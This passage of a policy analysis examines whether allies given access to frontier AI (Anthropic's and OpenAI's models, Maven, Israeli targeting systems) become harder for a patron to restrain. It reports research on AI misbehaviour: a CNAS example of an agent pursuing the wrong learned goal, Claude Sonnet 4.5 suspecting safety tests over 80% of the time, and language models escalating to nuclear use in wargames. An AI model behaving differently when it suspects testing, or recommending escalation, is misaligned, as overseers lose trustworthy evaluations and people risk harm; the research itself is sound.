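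All of these commitments bind Anthropic, and the allies who use the models have promised Washington nothing. An ally could therefore lose access because an American company had broken a promise. That would be an odd way to exercise leverage over the ally, and it wouldn't show the ally which of its behaviour Washington objects to.

### From Ankara to NATO's OpenAI models

The suspension alarmed European governments more than any theoretical warning had. An official French advisory council on AI called it "the materialization of the kill switch", according to Fried's Hudson Institute report, *Who Governs the Machine?* ENISA had reached its agreement with Anthropic only in early June, shortly before the order, according to the German Marshall Fund's *Frontier AI and Cybersecurity*. Days after the order, the Trump administration also asked OpenAI to release its next model, GPT-5.6, to a small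 group of approved partners first.

NATO leaders met in Ankara on July 7 and 8 with the dispute unresolved. Stanciuc reported that American agencies, including the National Security Agency (NSA), were by then testing Mythos for digital espionage as well as defence, while only a few allies, including Britain, had initially been able to evaluate it. European officials had been asking for access, and some governments were building their own defence AI. Estonia's cyber ambassador, Helen Popp, argued that allies could have every capability their adversaries had if they moved first. Stanciuc expected the summit's official business to barely touch on the subject.

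In these accounts, the allies complain of being left out, and Washington worries about leaks. Neither side seems to have asked what an ally might do to a rival with a model that can break into the rival's networks. In Snyder's terms, the Europeans feared abandonment, but the Americans were not yet worried that sharing such a model could lead to entrapment.

It was also unclear how much the government could demand of developers. Trump had signed an executive order on June 2 under which agencies would examine the newest models before release. Fried says the order requires companies to hand over the models. *NSA wants access to 'all' AI models, top official says* (DiMolfetta, 2026) calls the resulting testing programme voluntary, and Anthropic used the same word for the standard it promised to help write. Whether testing was voluntary may not have mattered much to a company that had just seen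 a competitor lose its best products in an afternoon.

Britain was the next ally to find its access in doubt. Its AI Security Institute, which tests frontier models for dangerous abilities, had helped to check Fable's safeguards in the weeks before the launch, according to Anthropic's June statement. The Trump administration later asked developers such as OpenAI and Anthropic not to give the institute new models before release. On October 11 the Telegraph reported that the administration had reversed this request, according to a Reuters story in The Straits Times, *US reverses course on Britain’s testing of AI models* (2026). The request alone had been enough to put Britain's access in doubt. It seems unlikely to have been a precaution against British recklessness, since the institute does not plan military operations.

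Allied access to frontier models grew much larger in November, when OpenAI announced that it was giving NATO's core institutions access to its cyber models through the NCIA. *OpenAI gives NATO access to most advanced cybersecurity AI* (Tucker, 2026) presented these models as the company's best. NATO's use has peaked at 300 billion tokens (words or parts of words) a month, counting both the text it sends and the text it gets back. Because AI agents reread the same material many times, this figure is a better measure of how heavily NATO uses the service than of how much it learns from it.

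Access comes through Daybreak, OpenAI's programme for vetted defenders. OpenAI's *Strengthening NATO and allied cyber defenses with AI* describes the permitted work as reviewing software, investigating suspicious activity, and finding and fixing flaws. *NATO's AI cyber defense work hits up to 300 billion OpenAI tokens* (Zorz, 2026) lists the national users as France's cybersecurity agency ANSSI, agencies in Germany and Poland, and Ukraine's Ministry of Digital Transformation. Ukraine, the only one of these countries at war, uses the models to protect civilian infrastructure.

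Early results are good. ENISA and the EU's computer emergency team examined 27 software projects with several companies' frontier models, including OpenAI's. The software's maintainers assessed 88 of the possible flaws and confirmed 95% as real. The NCIA's general manager, Dylan Browne, likewise said that what his agency learned would help it to "evaluate competing solutions". This matters for a patron because an institution that already works with more than one supplier is less vulnerable to a threat from any one of them, unless Washington orders them all to stop supplying it.

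### The company between patron and client

An arms manufacturer needs a government licence to sell a missile, and after delivery it has little say in who the buyer fires it at. The developer of a hosted model stays involved while the model is in use and sets its own terms, so an allied military may have to satisfy both the government and the developer, which do not always agree.

In July 2025 the Pentagon signed contracts worth up to $200 million each with Anthropic, Google, OpenAI and xAI to build prototypes for uses ranging from logistics to warfighting. *AI Giants Work Hand-in-Hand With the Pentagon, Contracts Reveal* (Biddle, 2026), which draws on more than 400 pages of records that The Intercept obtained through a lawsuit, reports that all four contracts provide for information to pass both ways between the company and the department. No other government is party to the contracts, but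 they show how closely a developer may work with a military customer.

Anthropic's terms barred using its Claude models for fully autonomous weapons and for mass surveillance inside the United States. The Pentagon accepted these terms at first. In early 2026, by Fried's account, it asked to use Claude for any lawful military purpose, and Anthropic refused. On February 27 Trump told federal agencies to stop using the company's technology, and Secretary of War Pete Hegseth labelled Anthropic a "supply chain risk", a label no American company had received before. Anthropic sued, and a judge in San Francisco blocked the label in March. In April an appeals court in Washington declined to suspend it, citing the government's interest in secure AI during a war.

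Fried thinks the Pentagon objected more to letting a company interpret the limits than to the limits themselves. A supplier that might suspend its service in a crisis is a military weakness, whatever its reasons. She adds that if each developer has its own rules, the same operation might comply with one company's policy and break another's. Allied ministries face all these problems, and the company's government might also intervene even if the company has no objection.

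The company and the patron can disagree about supporting an ally. Microsoft cut off some services to an Israeli military unit in 2025 while the United States was still arming Israel. A company could also keep serving an ally that Washington wanted to slow down, because the company earns money from every query. Officials would then need an order like the one in June to stop the company.

Published usage policies give some idea of which military uses the companies allow. Anthropic forbids customers from using its models to design or use weapons. Since 2024 it has said that it may relax some rules for selected government agencies, for example to let them analyse foreign intelligence. OpenAI dropped a general ban on "military and warfare" uses in January 2024. Its 2025 policy still bars the development and use of weapons, and requires OpenAI's approval for national security work. In February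 2025 Google removed from its principles a pledge not to build AI for weapons. These are default terms, and a defence ministry usually negotiates its own contract.

Such terms would probably not have stopped the air force that wanted to bomb a missile commander in a border town. A ban on fully autonomous weapons would not apply because officers chose the target, and a ban on domestic surveillance would not apply because the commander is a foreigner. A ban on using weapons might have stopped the strike if the company counted the search for a target as part of it, but no ministry would knowingly buy targeting software on those terms. The company's limits cover what it finds unacceptable in any war, whereas the patron in that story objected to one particular strike because the rival had a powerful ally, which no standard contract would mention.

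### Whether any of the terms limit the use of force

None of the government terms described here includes a rule about legitimate self-defence like the one in arms-export law. Lutnick's letter, the conditions on the Gulf's chips and the AUKUS exemption all deal with security, diversion or onward transfer. Arms-export law may itself apply to software made specially for military use, possibly including parts of a system like Maven, and the self-defence rule would then apply too. A general-purpose model falls under the ordinary export controls, which for a close ally do not depend on whether the war is defensive.

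Daybreak and Glasswing do restrict what customers may use the AI for, and the restriction has some value. A customer that used Mythos to shut down a rival's power grid would plainly be breaking it. But the restriction is hard to enforce, because the same search finds a flaw whether the searcher means to fix it or exploit it. Poland's computer emergency team used OpenAI's models to help find six flaws in the software of MikroTik, a maker of network equipment, which then fixed them. A less scrupulous agency could have kept the flaws secret and used them to break into an enemy's routers.

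Even training can blur the line between defensive and offensive use. Fox and Lion's *NATO uses up to 300 billion OpenAI tokens a month* (2026) reports that participants in Crossed Swords, an exercise held from November 2 to 6 by a NATO-accredited centre in Tallinn, used Daybreak to build and test AI agents for cyber operations, with an emphasis on human oversight. The exercise has traditionally trained allied teams in offensive methods because defenders need to know them.

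A client that used the AI only for defence could still become bolder. In the crisis game, anything that reduces what a state expects to lose in a war makes it more willing to start one. A government that no longer fears for its banks and power stations has less to lose by bombing its neighbour, even if it complies fully with OpenAI's and Anthropic's terms. Missile defences raise the same problem, which patrons have seldom solved through contracts.

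OpenAI says its work with NATO follows the alliance's commitment to safe and responsible AI, according to Anadolu Agency's *OpenAI, siber güvenlik modellerini NATO'nun erişimine sunacak* (2026). NATO's 2021 principles require its AI to be lawful, reliable and open to human control. An ally could still use reliable software to carry out a lawful strike that its patron had urged it not to make.

For a US government worried about escalation, the most useful clause may be Anthropic's promise to disclose malicious activity involving Fable or Mythos. If the promise covers an allied agency that uses the model against a third country, Washington could learn of a cyber operation while the agency was still preparing it, and have time to object. This would depend on Anthropic noticing the activity and being willing to call a friendly government malicious.

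## How could AI change what an ally does in a crisis?

Most of the published terms let an ally decide for itself when to use force, so the effect of shared AI in a crisis depends largely on what the ally uses it for. Five uses matter most: combining intelligence, picking targets, planning operations, finding flaws in software and guiding weapons. The table shows how each probably changes the four quantities that determine whether a patron can restrain its client. The entries are inferences from how the tools work, not measurements.

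| Use | Client's willingness | Client's ability | Patron's leverage | Patron's warning time |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Combining intelligence | Either way, since a clear picture can calm or tempt | Up | Down, unless the patron hosts the system or supplies the data | Shorter, unless the patron sees the same picture |
| Picking targets | Up | Up | Down, with the same exception | Shorter |
| Planning operations | Up, if the plan looks safer than it is | Up | Slightly down | Shorter |
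| Finding software flaws | Up | Up | Down, because the client keeps what it finds | Almost none |
| Guiding weapons | Up for starting a fight, down for avenging a loss | Up | Down, if the software runs on the weapon | Shorter |

### Finding targets without the patron

In the story of the missile commander, the patron lost its veto because the client could find the commander without the patron's analysts. Figures for the Maven Smart System, which NATO also uses, suggest how large that change could be. *What is Human in Judgment* (Kahn, Horowitz and Samotin, 2026) reports that the US Army's 18th Airborne Corps, with 20 people and Maven, matched a targeting cell from the 2003 invasion of Iraq that had needed more than 2,000.

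That saving in staff matters more to a small ally than to the United States, which already had the 2,000 people. A country that could never staff such a cell can find 20 officers, and the Belfer Center's *Code, Command, and Conflict* points out that it can license a general-purpose model instead of paying to build one. But the corps also had data from American satellites and aircraft. An ally with the same software and few sensors would find fewer targets, so a patron that supplies the images keeps a good deal of leverage even if it gives the software away.

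An ally may also use the data it receives for purposes the supplier didn't intend. According to *Allies and Artificial Intelligence*, Turkey may have used intelligence meant for the fight against the Islamic State to attack Kurdish forces in northern Syria. Agencies usually reduce this risk by sharing finished reports, which leave out most of the technical detail, but AI systems need raw images and intercepts in far larger quantities. An ally can search a month of raw drone video for anyone it wants to find, so the video can be misused in many more ways than a report about one convoy.

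More targets also give the patron less chance to object. A patron can argue about one strike if it hears in time, but it can hardly argue about a hundred a day. The client's own ministers would probably stop discussing individual strikes and approve categories instead, such as missile crews within 50 kilometres of the border. A target that was very dangerous to strike could then be approved because it fell within a category the patron had accepted.

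Better targeting can also remove some causes of escalation. The Belfer Center describes systems that look for civilians or for the symbols on humanitarian sites, and pause an attack when they find them. A rival has less to avenge if a strike kills only a launcher's crew than if it destroys the whole street. More precise targeting would not have satisfied the patron in the story, though, because it objected to killing that commander at all.

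### Plans that ignore the rival's friends

Language models can draft plans, and the Belfer Center expects AI to reduce the number of analysts needed for a war game. When allies plan together, the patron's officers help write the plan, which gives them an early chance to object. An ally that can plan well with software has less reason to invite them.

The software may also competently pursue the wrong goal. *Off Target* (2026), a paper from the Center for a New American Security (CNAS), a Washington think tank, describes an AI agent that researchers trained to reach a coin at the end of an obstacle course. During training, the coin was always at the far right. When the researchers moved it, the agent ignored it and still ran to the right-hand edge.

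CNAS worries that a military system could learn in this way to succeed tactically without regard for escalation. Suppose a developer rewards a planning model for destroying launchers in thousands of simulated battles, and no third country joins any of them. The model will do very well in tests. It will also recommend bombing the house in the border town, because its training never included the risk that the rival's powerful ally would join the war. A more capable model trained the same way would plan the raid better but still not account for that risk.

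The ally would inherit this fault from its supplier and would probably find it harder to detect than the supplier would. In its January 2026 AI strategy, the Pentagon judged that "the risks of not moving fast enough outweigh the risks of imperfect alignment". An ally that buys the same systems also accepts the risks of imperfect alignment, even though the Pentagon made that judgement.

### Breaking into networks

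Models that find software flaws let a small cyber unit do the work of a much larger one. They also weaken the patron's leverage in a way that targeting software does not. Even if the patron ends access to a hosted model, the client can still exploit the flaws it has found until somebody fixes the software. The patron also gets very little warning of an attack, since no troops move and the early work looks the same as defence.

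A cyber attack may still be the least violent choice available. After Iran shot down an American naval drone in 2019, the United States replied with a cyber attack instead of air strikes. A patron might prefer that its client disable a radar station with software rather than bomb it.

The greater danger is probably that a rival will misjudge who was responsible for an intrusion. If the rival knows that the client uses an American model, it may blame the United States for something the client did without telling American officials. The United States would then face retaliation without having had a chance to stop the client.

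### Weapons without crews

Uncrewed weapons lower a client's expected losses, which in the crisis game makes it more willing both to threaten and to resist. The Belfer Center adds that such weapons make a threat credible without a large mobilisation. That should worry a patron, because a mobilisation takes days and is easy to see, which gives the patron warning.

Crewless weapons may also make a crisis easier to stop. In *Wargame of Drones*, Lin-Greenberg (2022) tested this with 28 people who had military experience. He divided them at random into seven teams and gave each 30 minutes to plan a response for a senior commander. In the scenario, a fictional country called Katunia shoots down an unarmed American reconnaissance aircraft over Dakastan, an American ally with which Katunia has a territorial dispute. Three teams learned that the aircraft's crew of four had died, while the other four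 teams learned that it was a drone.

All three teams that lost a crew proposed military strikes on Katunia, but none of the four drone teams did, preferring measures such as diplomatic protests, a threat of sanctions, fighter escorts for later flights and a show of force near the border. If the type of aircraft had made no difference, and three of the seven teams had wanted strikes anyway, the probability of such a clean split would have been 1 in 35. Seven teams is a very small sample, though a survey experiment with military officers gave similar results.

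Real events fit the pattern. Turkey shot down a Russian drone in October 2015 and Russia ignored it. A month later Turkey shot down a Russian jet, and Russia bombed Turkish-backed rebels and supply convoys in Syria.

The lost aircraft in the wargame belonged to the patron, so the result is most relevant to entanglement. It suggests that a patron that watches over its ally with drones is less likely to end up fighting for it than one that sends pilots. The wargame doesn't show whether a client would be as calm about losing its own drones, and Lin-Greenberg notes that a state with a small fleet would run out of patience sooner.

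The two effects of drones work in opposite directions. Suppose, with invented numbers, that drones lead a client to fly three times as many missions along a disputed border, but that each mission is half as likely to end in an exchange of strikes. The chance of an exchange would still rise by about half.

The drones in the wargame also had human pilots on the ground. A weapon that chooses its own targets could attack a great power's forces by mistake, and Kempkey and colleagues list this as one way a proxy war could spread. The patron could not prevent such an attack by talking to the client, because the client would not have decided on it.

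### How far officers trust the machine

Automation bias is the tendency to rely on a machine more than its accuracy justifies. The opposite mistake, algorithm aversion, is to reject a machine's advice when it is better than one's own judgement. Either could cause a disaster in a crisis, but automation bias is the greater worry for a patron, because an officer who trusts the software too much is unlikely to ask an ally for a second opinion.

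In May 2025, Kahn and colleagues tested 236 US Army cadets at West Point. Each cadet looked at pictures of aircraft for 7 or 10 seconds and decided from the shape of the wings and tail whether they were friendly or hostile. An adviser then gave an opinion, which might be wrong, and the cadet could change the answer. The researchers described the adviser either as an AI or as a human analyst, and either as thoroughly tested or as still in training. They compared the cadets with 702 members of the public of similar age and education, from nine countries, who had taken the same test in 2022.

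On the easier pictures, where a careful person could check the answer, the cadets followed wrong advice from the AI in 3.9% of all trials and the public in 9.0%. Counting only the trials in which the advice was wrong, the researchers' statistical model gives about 8% for cadets and 18% for the public. The cadets changed 8.5% of their answers when the adviser was thoroughly tested and 4.6% when it was still in training. Whether the adviser was a human or an AI made little difference.

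The study also reports that both groups rejected correct advice from the AI about 45% of the time, which would make aversion to AI advice a much more common failing than over-reliance on it. That figure probably overstates the problem, because it seems to include trials where the cadet was right from the start and had no reason to change. Each cadet saw five of the easier pictures, and four of the nine experimental conditions used an AI adviser, which makes about 524 trials. The figure is based on 516 trials, so it seems to cover nearly all of them.

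These results are fairly encouraging for a patron because they suggest that training helps, and a patron can supply training along with software. But the cadets had also chosen an army career, knew more about AI than the public and had done better in the practice rounds, which may help explain the results. Nor does anyone know whether the cadets would behave the same way years later, as tired majors in the third week of a war.

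*Bending the Automation Bias Curve* (Horowitz and Kahn, 2023), the survey that supplied the public sample, suggests that an ally is most at risk when its officers have some experience with AI but not much. In the survey, 9,000 adults in the nine countries did the same task. People who knew least about AI changed their answer on its advice 20% of the time, compared with 25% for people with a moderate background in AI and 16% for those with the most. The differences are small, and some of the changes were improvements. Still, an ally that has just received its patron's best model will have many officers in the middle group, who are impressed by AI but lack the experience to be suspicious of it.

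Air-defence crews have shot down the wrong aircraft both by relying on automated systems and by overruling them. *AI Safety and Automation Bias* (Kahn, Probasco and Kinoshita, 2024) examines US Army and Navy incidents of both kinds. In 2003, American Patriot missile batteries, whose crews relied by default on automatic settings, shot down a British Tornado and a US Navy jet, killing three allied airmen. In 1988, the combat system on the American cruiser *Vincennes* correctly identified an Iranian airliner as civilian, but the crew overruled it and shot the airliner down.

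Better software will not necessarily stop officers from relying on it too much. A 2016 review by Lyell and Coiera found that people make more automation-bias errors with a machine that is consistently accurate than with one whose accuracy varies. A frontier model would make fewer mistakes than an older system, but officers would probably be less ready for the ones it did make.

### Language models in simulated crises

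Officers may soon ask language models what to do in a crisis, as well as where the enemy is. In *AI Arms and Influence*, Payne (2026) had OpenAI's GPT-5.2, Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4 and Google's Gemini 3 Flash lead rival nuclear powers in 21 games totaling 329 turns. Both sides moved at the same time. On each turn, each model assessed the situation, predicted its opponent's move, announced its intention and then chose an action, which could differ from the announcement. The actions ranged from surrender to all-out nuclear war. Occasionally the program replaced a model's choice with a more violent one to simulate an accident.

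The models were very aggressive. Claude used tactical nuclear weapons in 86% of its games, Gemini in 79% and GPT-5.2 in 64%. When one side took a nuclear-level action, meaning a nuclear alert or anything more severe, the other de-escalated only 25% of the time. Eight of the available actions were concessions, from a token one to surrender, and no model ever chose one, even when losing. The most peaceful action any model took was to return to the starting position, which made up 6.9% of choices.

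GPT-5.2 used tactical nuclear weapons in 17% of its open-ended games and in every game with a time limit. Payne cannot fully separate the effect of the deadline from the rest of the scenario, because the games with time limits also had different stakes. But the result suggests that a model's calm behaviour in ordinary tests may not carry over to an ultimatum.

The lack of concessions in the software's advice matters most for restraint, because a patron holding a client back is usually asking it to accept a small loss, such as leaving a rocket attack unanswered or evacuating an island. A government whose software always lists ways to retaliate and never suggests giving way will find that request harder to accept.

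Earlier experiments had similar results. *Managing Escalation in Off-the-Shelf Large Language Models* (2025) describes a 2024 experiment in which Rivera and colleagues had five models run simulated countries through a 14-day crisis, choosing from 27 actions. All five escalated, sometimes suddenly, and the worst was a version of GPT-4 without the usual training on human feedback. Lamparth, Corso and colleagues compared language models with 107 national security experts in a simulated crisis between the United States and China. Payne reports that the models were significantly more aggressive than the experts and very sensitive to how the scenario was worded.

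These tendencies can change. *Managing Escalation in Off-the-Shelf Large Language Models* reran the 2024 wargame with simple changes that need no technical skill, and the models escalated much less. Careful setup might therefore make an ally's software more cautious than Payne's players. But a client that dislikes its patron's caution could also set up a downloadable model to be bolder.

### What simulations leave out

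In Payne's simulations, the models acted as president and made the decisions themselves, so the results don't measure the effect of human review. In a real command, a model would more likely draft options for a staff officer, who would pass some of them to a general, who would take one or two to a minister. People at each step can reject a bad option, but they can also let it through because everybody assumes that somebody else has checked it.

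Human wargames have a related weakness. Lin-Greenberg warns that they can show an action is plausible but cannot predict what leaders will do, and that low stakes and short timelines may lead players to take more risks than they would in reality. His players were planning for a commander, but in a real crisis politicians would have the final say.

The models may also detect that the crisis isn't real. CNAS reports that in some safety tests, Claude Sonnet 4.5 showed signs of suspecting a test more than 80% of the time, compared with under 10% for Sonnet 4, the version in Payne's games. If that trend continues, it will be harder for researchers to learn from war games how newer models would behave in a real war.

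Comparing models with the historical record would help. *Strategic Coercion Within Alliances* (2026) compares eight models' choices in a simulated dispute over control of Greenland with human behaviour in territorial disputes involving superpowers between 1945 and 2015. That game is about pressure within an alliance. None of the experiments described here pairs a client that wants to strike with a patron that wants to stop it, so none measures restraint directly.

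### The argument about lost slack

Kempkey and colleagues make the most direct argument that AI weakens restraint. They divide the path from a small war to a great-power war into three steps: great powers get involved on opposite sides, their involvement creates pressure to escalate, and their attempts to calm things down fail. They multiply the probabilities of these steps to get the probability of a great-power war.

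The Cold War produced dozens of proxy wars, and none of them became a war between the United States and the Soviet Union. Kempkey and colleagues say Korea came closest, although Chinese and American troops fought each other there for more than two years. They credit restraint for this outcome, because the pressure to escalate was real. American early-warning systems produced 1,152 moderately serious false alarms between 1977 and 1984, nearly three a week. In 58 cases where a great power had committed itself to defending an ally, the adversary escalated anyway 41% of the time.

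They credit the hours available to decide, the loose tie between patron and proxy, the lines of communication that the two sides had built over decades, and a shared understanding of nuclear red lines. They call the loose tie slack. It helped because the other superpower could choose to believe a patron that disowned its client.

Shared AI could make it harder for a patron to distance itself from a client's actions. If the patron's company hosts the model and its satellites supply the images, the patron has contributed to every strike that relies on them, and few will believe a denial. Faster operations also leave less time to respond. A rival could also forge messages between allies. *Allies and Artificial Intelligence* describes a 2019 case in which criminals cloned the voice of a British energy executive and got an employee to transfer hundreds of thousands of dollars. In a crisis, a forged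 call could persuade a client that its patron had approved a strike.

A small loss of restraint could cause many more confrontations to escalate. Suppose great powers currently defuse 99 out of 100 dangerous confrontations, and AI lowers that to 95. Five would then escalate instead of one.

The fact that no Cold War proxy war became a superpower war rules out a very high risk of escalation, but not a smaller one that is still worrying. If there were 40 proxy wars and each had a 5% chance of becoming a superpower war, there would still be about a 13% chance that none did. If each had a 2% chance, that figure would be about 45%.

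Kempkey and colleagues conclude only that this path is "somewhat likely" to raise the risk of great-power war, and that the increase may be small. Their two main reasons for caution are that better warning and communication tools might offset the damage and that deniability may survive. Russia's use of proxies in eastern Ukraine from 2014 let it pursue its aims without a direct clash with NATO. Tension with the West grew much worse in 2022, when Russia gave up that approach and invaded openly.

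Slack is also less useful to a patron that wants restraint than their argument implies. Loose ties make it easier for a patron to disown its client, but they also make it easier for the client to ignore the patron. A patron whose software runs inside the client's headquarters will struggle to deny involvement, but it has more leverage over the client. Whether that tradeoff is worthwhile depends on whether the patron is more afraid of being blamed for the client's strikes or of failing to prevent them.

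### What a shared picture could prevent

Some crises grow because governments misjudge each other, and AI could make such misjudgments less common. Mahnken, Sharp and Kim argue that drones watching a rival's forces discourage surprise attacks because the defender will see them coming, a theory they call "deterrence by detection". AI that analyzes the drone video quickly should strengthen this effect.

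A shared system, like the logs of a hosted model, may show the patron what the client is preparing. In a joint headquarters that uses one system, officers from one country might notice another country's staff building an unusual target list. The patron's warning time depends on when it finds out as well as on how fast the client works. If the client used to take two days to prepare a strike, but the patron learned of it only when the aircraft took off, the patron had no warning during the preparation. If the client now takes two hours and the patron can see the preparation from the start, the patron has more warning than before.

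*Artificial Intelligence and the Future of Strategic Stability*, which is about nuclear risk, argues that psychology and organisations will shape the effects of AI more than the technology itself. If so, the same software might restrain one ally and embolden another. It also suggests that confidence-building measures, which the superpowers developed during the Cold War, could help military AI to improve security. Allies could arrange similar measures among themselves far more easily than enemies can.

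The weak point in the case for shared systems is that the client chooses what to put in them. A client planning something its patron would oppose has good reason to do that part of the work elsewhere, with its own officers and a downloadable model. The patron would then see only routine work in the shared system, and might be more confident that nothing unusual was planned than if it had seen nothing. The client would have to use an older model without the patron's data. That could be a serious handicap in a long campaign, but finding one man in one house may not need the best model.

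## Have allies used shared AI to go further than the patron wanted?

There is no public case in which an ally clearly used its patron's AI for an attack that the patron opposed and that the ally could not have carried out without it. Israel and Ukraine come closest. Both have used American software in war and have carried out attacks that Washington had discouraged or learned of too late to stop.

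For each attack, the table lists what the patron wanted, what the client did, whether AI from the patron's side made it possible, and whether the client would have done it anyway. Reporters can usually establish the first two, because officials who feel ignored tend to talk. The last two columns contain judgements, because the answers depend on files that neither government has released.

| What the client did | What Washington wanted | AI from the American side | Would the client have done it anyway? |
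|---|---|---|---|
| Israel bombed Gaza heavily from October 2023 | A less intense campaign and fewer civilian deaths | Transcription, translation and search on a large scale | Yes, but perhaps more slowly |
| Israel attacked Iran in June 2025 | In public, more time for talks | Possible, but nobody has named a model | Almost certainly |
| Israel struck Doha in September 2025 | A reply from Hamas to its peace proposal | None reported | Yes |
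| Israel struck Iran in March and June 2026 against Trump's stated wishes | Restraint, at least in public | Probably some | Yes |
| Ukraine struck Russian refineries in 2024 | An end to the strikes | Perhaps some allied data | Yes |
| Ukraine struck Russian early-warning radars in 2024 | No attacks on them | None reported | Yes |
| Ukraine attacked bomber bases in June 2025 | Peace talks, and nobody had told it of the attack | None reported | Yes |

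### Israel's targeting systems and the American cloud

Israel built its main targeting software itself. *Israel's Targeting AI*, from the British defence think tank RUSI, explains that the Israel Defense Forces (IDF) set up a directorate of several hundred soldiers and analysts to build a "bank" of targets before a war began, because it had been running short of targets. Its system Habsora ("the Gospel") reportedly combines drone video, intercepted calls and other surveillance to suggest places to strike. Aviv Kochavi, a former head of the IDF, said in 2023 that analysts used to find about 50 targets a year in Gaza, and that the software had found 100 in one day during the 2021 war.

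Lavender, another Israeli system, helped to list 37,000 people as potential targets in the first weeks of the war that followed Hamas's attack of October 7, 2023, according to GRIP (2025), a Belgian peace research institute. RUSI's *The Israel Defense Forces' Use of AI in Gaza* cites reporting by +972 Magazine that the military tolerated a misidentification rate of about 10%, which would be roughly 3,700 people on a list that long. The IDF (2024) describes both systems as aids to its analysts and disputes reports that they choose targets on their own.

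American companies supplied much of the computing around these systems. *Israel's use of Microsoft and OpenAI raises questions* (Mednick, Burke and Biesecker, 2025), an Associated Press investigation based on internal company data, found that by March 2024 the Israeli military was using Microsoft and OpenAI models almost 200 times as much as before the October attack. The data it kept on Microsoft's servers had doubled by July 2024, to more than 13.6 petabytes. Google and Amazon also sell the military cloud and AI services under a $1.2 billion contract from 2021, and Palantir has a partnership with the military. The 200-fold rise started from an unknown and probably small base, so it doesn't show how much the military depended on these models.

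An Israeli intelligence officer told Mednick and colleagues that Microsoft's cloud, Azure, transcribes and translates intercepted calls and messages. An analyst can then search the text for, say, two people giving each other directions, and check the result against Israel's own targeting systems to find where they are. So the American software helped prepare the evidence, and Israeli officers and software used it to identify targets. Errors in that preparation could still lead to a wrong strike, and one officer had seen targeting mistakes that began with bad machine translations from Arabic to Hebrew.

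Microsoft acknowledged in May 2025 that it had supplied AI to the Israeli defence ministry but said it had found no evidence that anyone had used the technology to harm people in Gaza, Fortune reported. The company could see little of what the ministry did, so its finding is weak evidence either way.

Gaza is the most plausible case of shared AI helping a client to go further than its patron wanted, although it involved no single act of defiance. In December 2023 Joe Biden complained of "indiscriminate bombing", while his officials pressed Israel to move to smaller, more targeted operations. The Israeli military's use of American AI models rose steeply in the same months. Colonel Racheli Dembinsky, its top information technology officer, has said that AI gave the military "very significant operational effectiveness" in Gaza. The war had strained the military's own servers and pushed it towards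 outside suppliers, which suggests that it would have processed fewer intercepts without American cloud services, at least for a while.

Without the extra computing, the Israeli military would not necessarily have dropped fewer bombs. It already had the Habsora targeting system, and the government had decided to destroy Hamas before the extra computing was in place. With fewer transcripts, the military might have struck fewer places, or just as many on weaker evidence. The United States also kept sending bombs, which were harder to replace than a translation service.

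### Iran in June 2025

Israel attacked Iran on June 13, 2025, two days before American and Iranian negotiators were due to meet in Oman. Donald Trump had said publicly the day before that he did not want Israel to "go in" while a deal still looked possible. A year later, Prime Minister Benjamin Netanyahu said he had told Trump about the plan but had not asked for permission (Fox, 2026, *Netanyahu says informed Trump of Iran strike, didn't seek approval*).

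It is unclear whether Israel defied Trump when it attacked Iran. Trump praised the attack afterwards and said he had known about it, and some Israeli officials claimed that the public disagreement had been a ruse to keep Iran off its guard. Nine days after Israel began, American bombers struck three Iranian nuclear sites. If Trump had really wanted Israel to wait, then Israel drew the United States into a war, but otherwise there was no loss of restraint.

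AI helped Israel choose its targets in Iran. *Israel's spy agency used AI and smuggled-in drones to prepare attack* (Euronews, 2025), an Associated Press report based on interviews with ten current and former Israeli officials, quotes an intelligence officer who said the latest AI sifted the data Israel had collected. His job was to list Iranian generals, including where they worked and spent their free time. He did not say who made the AI, but the Israeli military was already using American models on intelligence from Gaza and Lebanon, so it may well have used them on Iran too.

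But the attack needed much that no model could supply. Mossad, Israel's foreign intelligence agency, and the military had prepared it for at least three years. Agents smuggled small armed drones into Iran in vehicles and placed weapons near its air-defence sites. More than 200 Israeli aircraft, many of them American-made F-35s, then struck over 100 targets, according to *Ungentlemanly Robots*, a report from the Washington think tank CSIS. The officials who spoke to ProPublica called the commando raids pivotal because they let the air force bomb for days without losing a plane. Netanyahu had also wanted to attack Iran's nuclear programme for well over a decade. Faster sorting of intercepts may have put more generals on the target list, but it is hard to believe that it decided whether Israel would attack.

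### Doha

On September 9, 2025, Israel tried to kill Hamas leaders in Doha, Qatar, while they were discussing Trump's latest proposal for peace in Gaza. Qatar was mediating the talks and hosts a large American air base. Trump wrote that the attack was Netanyahu's decision and that it did not "advance Israel or America's goals" (Michigan Public, 2025).

Washington had almost no warning of Israel's strike in Qatar. American forces saw Israeli jets heading for the Gulf and asked what they were doing, but by the time Israel explained, its missiles were in the air, according to Axios' *Israel's attack in Qatar infuriated Trump advisers, officials say* (2025). Trump learned of the attack from General Dan Caine, chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff, and not from Israel, as Holmes and Liptak reported for CNN. His envoy Steve Witkoff had met one of Netanyahu's closest advisers the day before and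 heard nothing about it. The White House's accounts were not entirely consistent, as Naharnet's *White House says Israel informed US about Qatar strike* (2025) quotes an official who said the government had been "informed in advance". Both accounts would be true if Israel gave a few minutes' notice.

Israel kept the warning short through secrecy and its choice of weapon. Just Security, an American journal on security law, describes reports that the aircraft fired ballistic missiles into space, which avoided Saudi airspace and left nobody time to object. A client with good aircraft that keeps its plans secret can therefore leave its patron no warning time, whether or not AI sped up the planning. Danny Danon, Israel's ambassador to the United Nations, said, "Sometimes we make decisions and inform the United States," according to The Journal.

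The missiles killed several people but missed the senior leaders. Three weeks later Netanyahu phoned Qatar's prime minister from the White House to apologise, and Trump signed an order promising to treat an attack on Qatar as a threat to the United States. So Washington still had leverage over Israel, but used it only after the strike.

### The 2026 war with Iran

Israel and the United States attacked Iran together on February 28, 2026. *How Trump's Iran war was betrayed by AI* (O'Connor, 2026) reported that the Maven Smart System helped them hit more than 1,000 targets in the first 24 hours and 13,000 within a month. In this case, the patron was the heaviest known user of its own AI and had chosen to go to war.

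Israel does not seem to have needed Maven to find its share of the targets. Hvylya, a Ukrainian news site summarising an article in The Economist, reports that Israeli planners astonished the Americans by arriving with a bank of thousands of Iranian targets, each already matched to a suitable weapon. A general who knew both countries' operations said that Israel let its software generate targets with more autonomy than he would ever have been allowed to give it. Mossad and Unit 8200, Israel's signals intelligence unit, had spent years learning to follow Iran's leaders from minute to minute, according to The Philadelphia Inquirer (2026). They had worked with the CIA and the National Security Agency on covert operations against Iran for much longer. Washington cannot take back what Israeli officers learned from those agencies, and outsiders cannot separate it from what the Israelis worked out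 for themselves.

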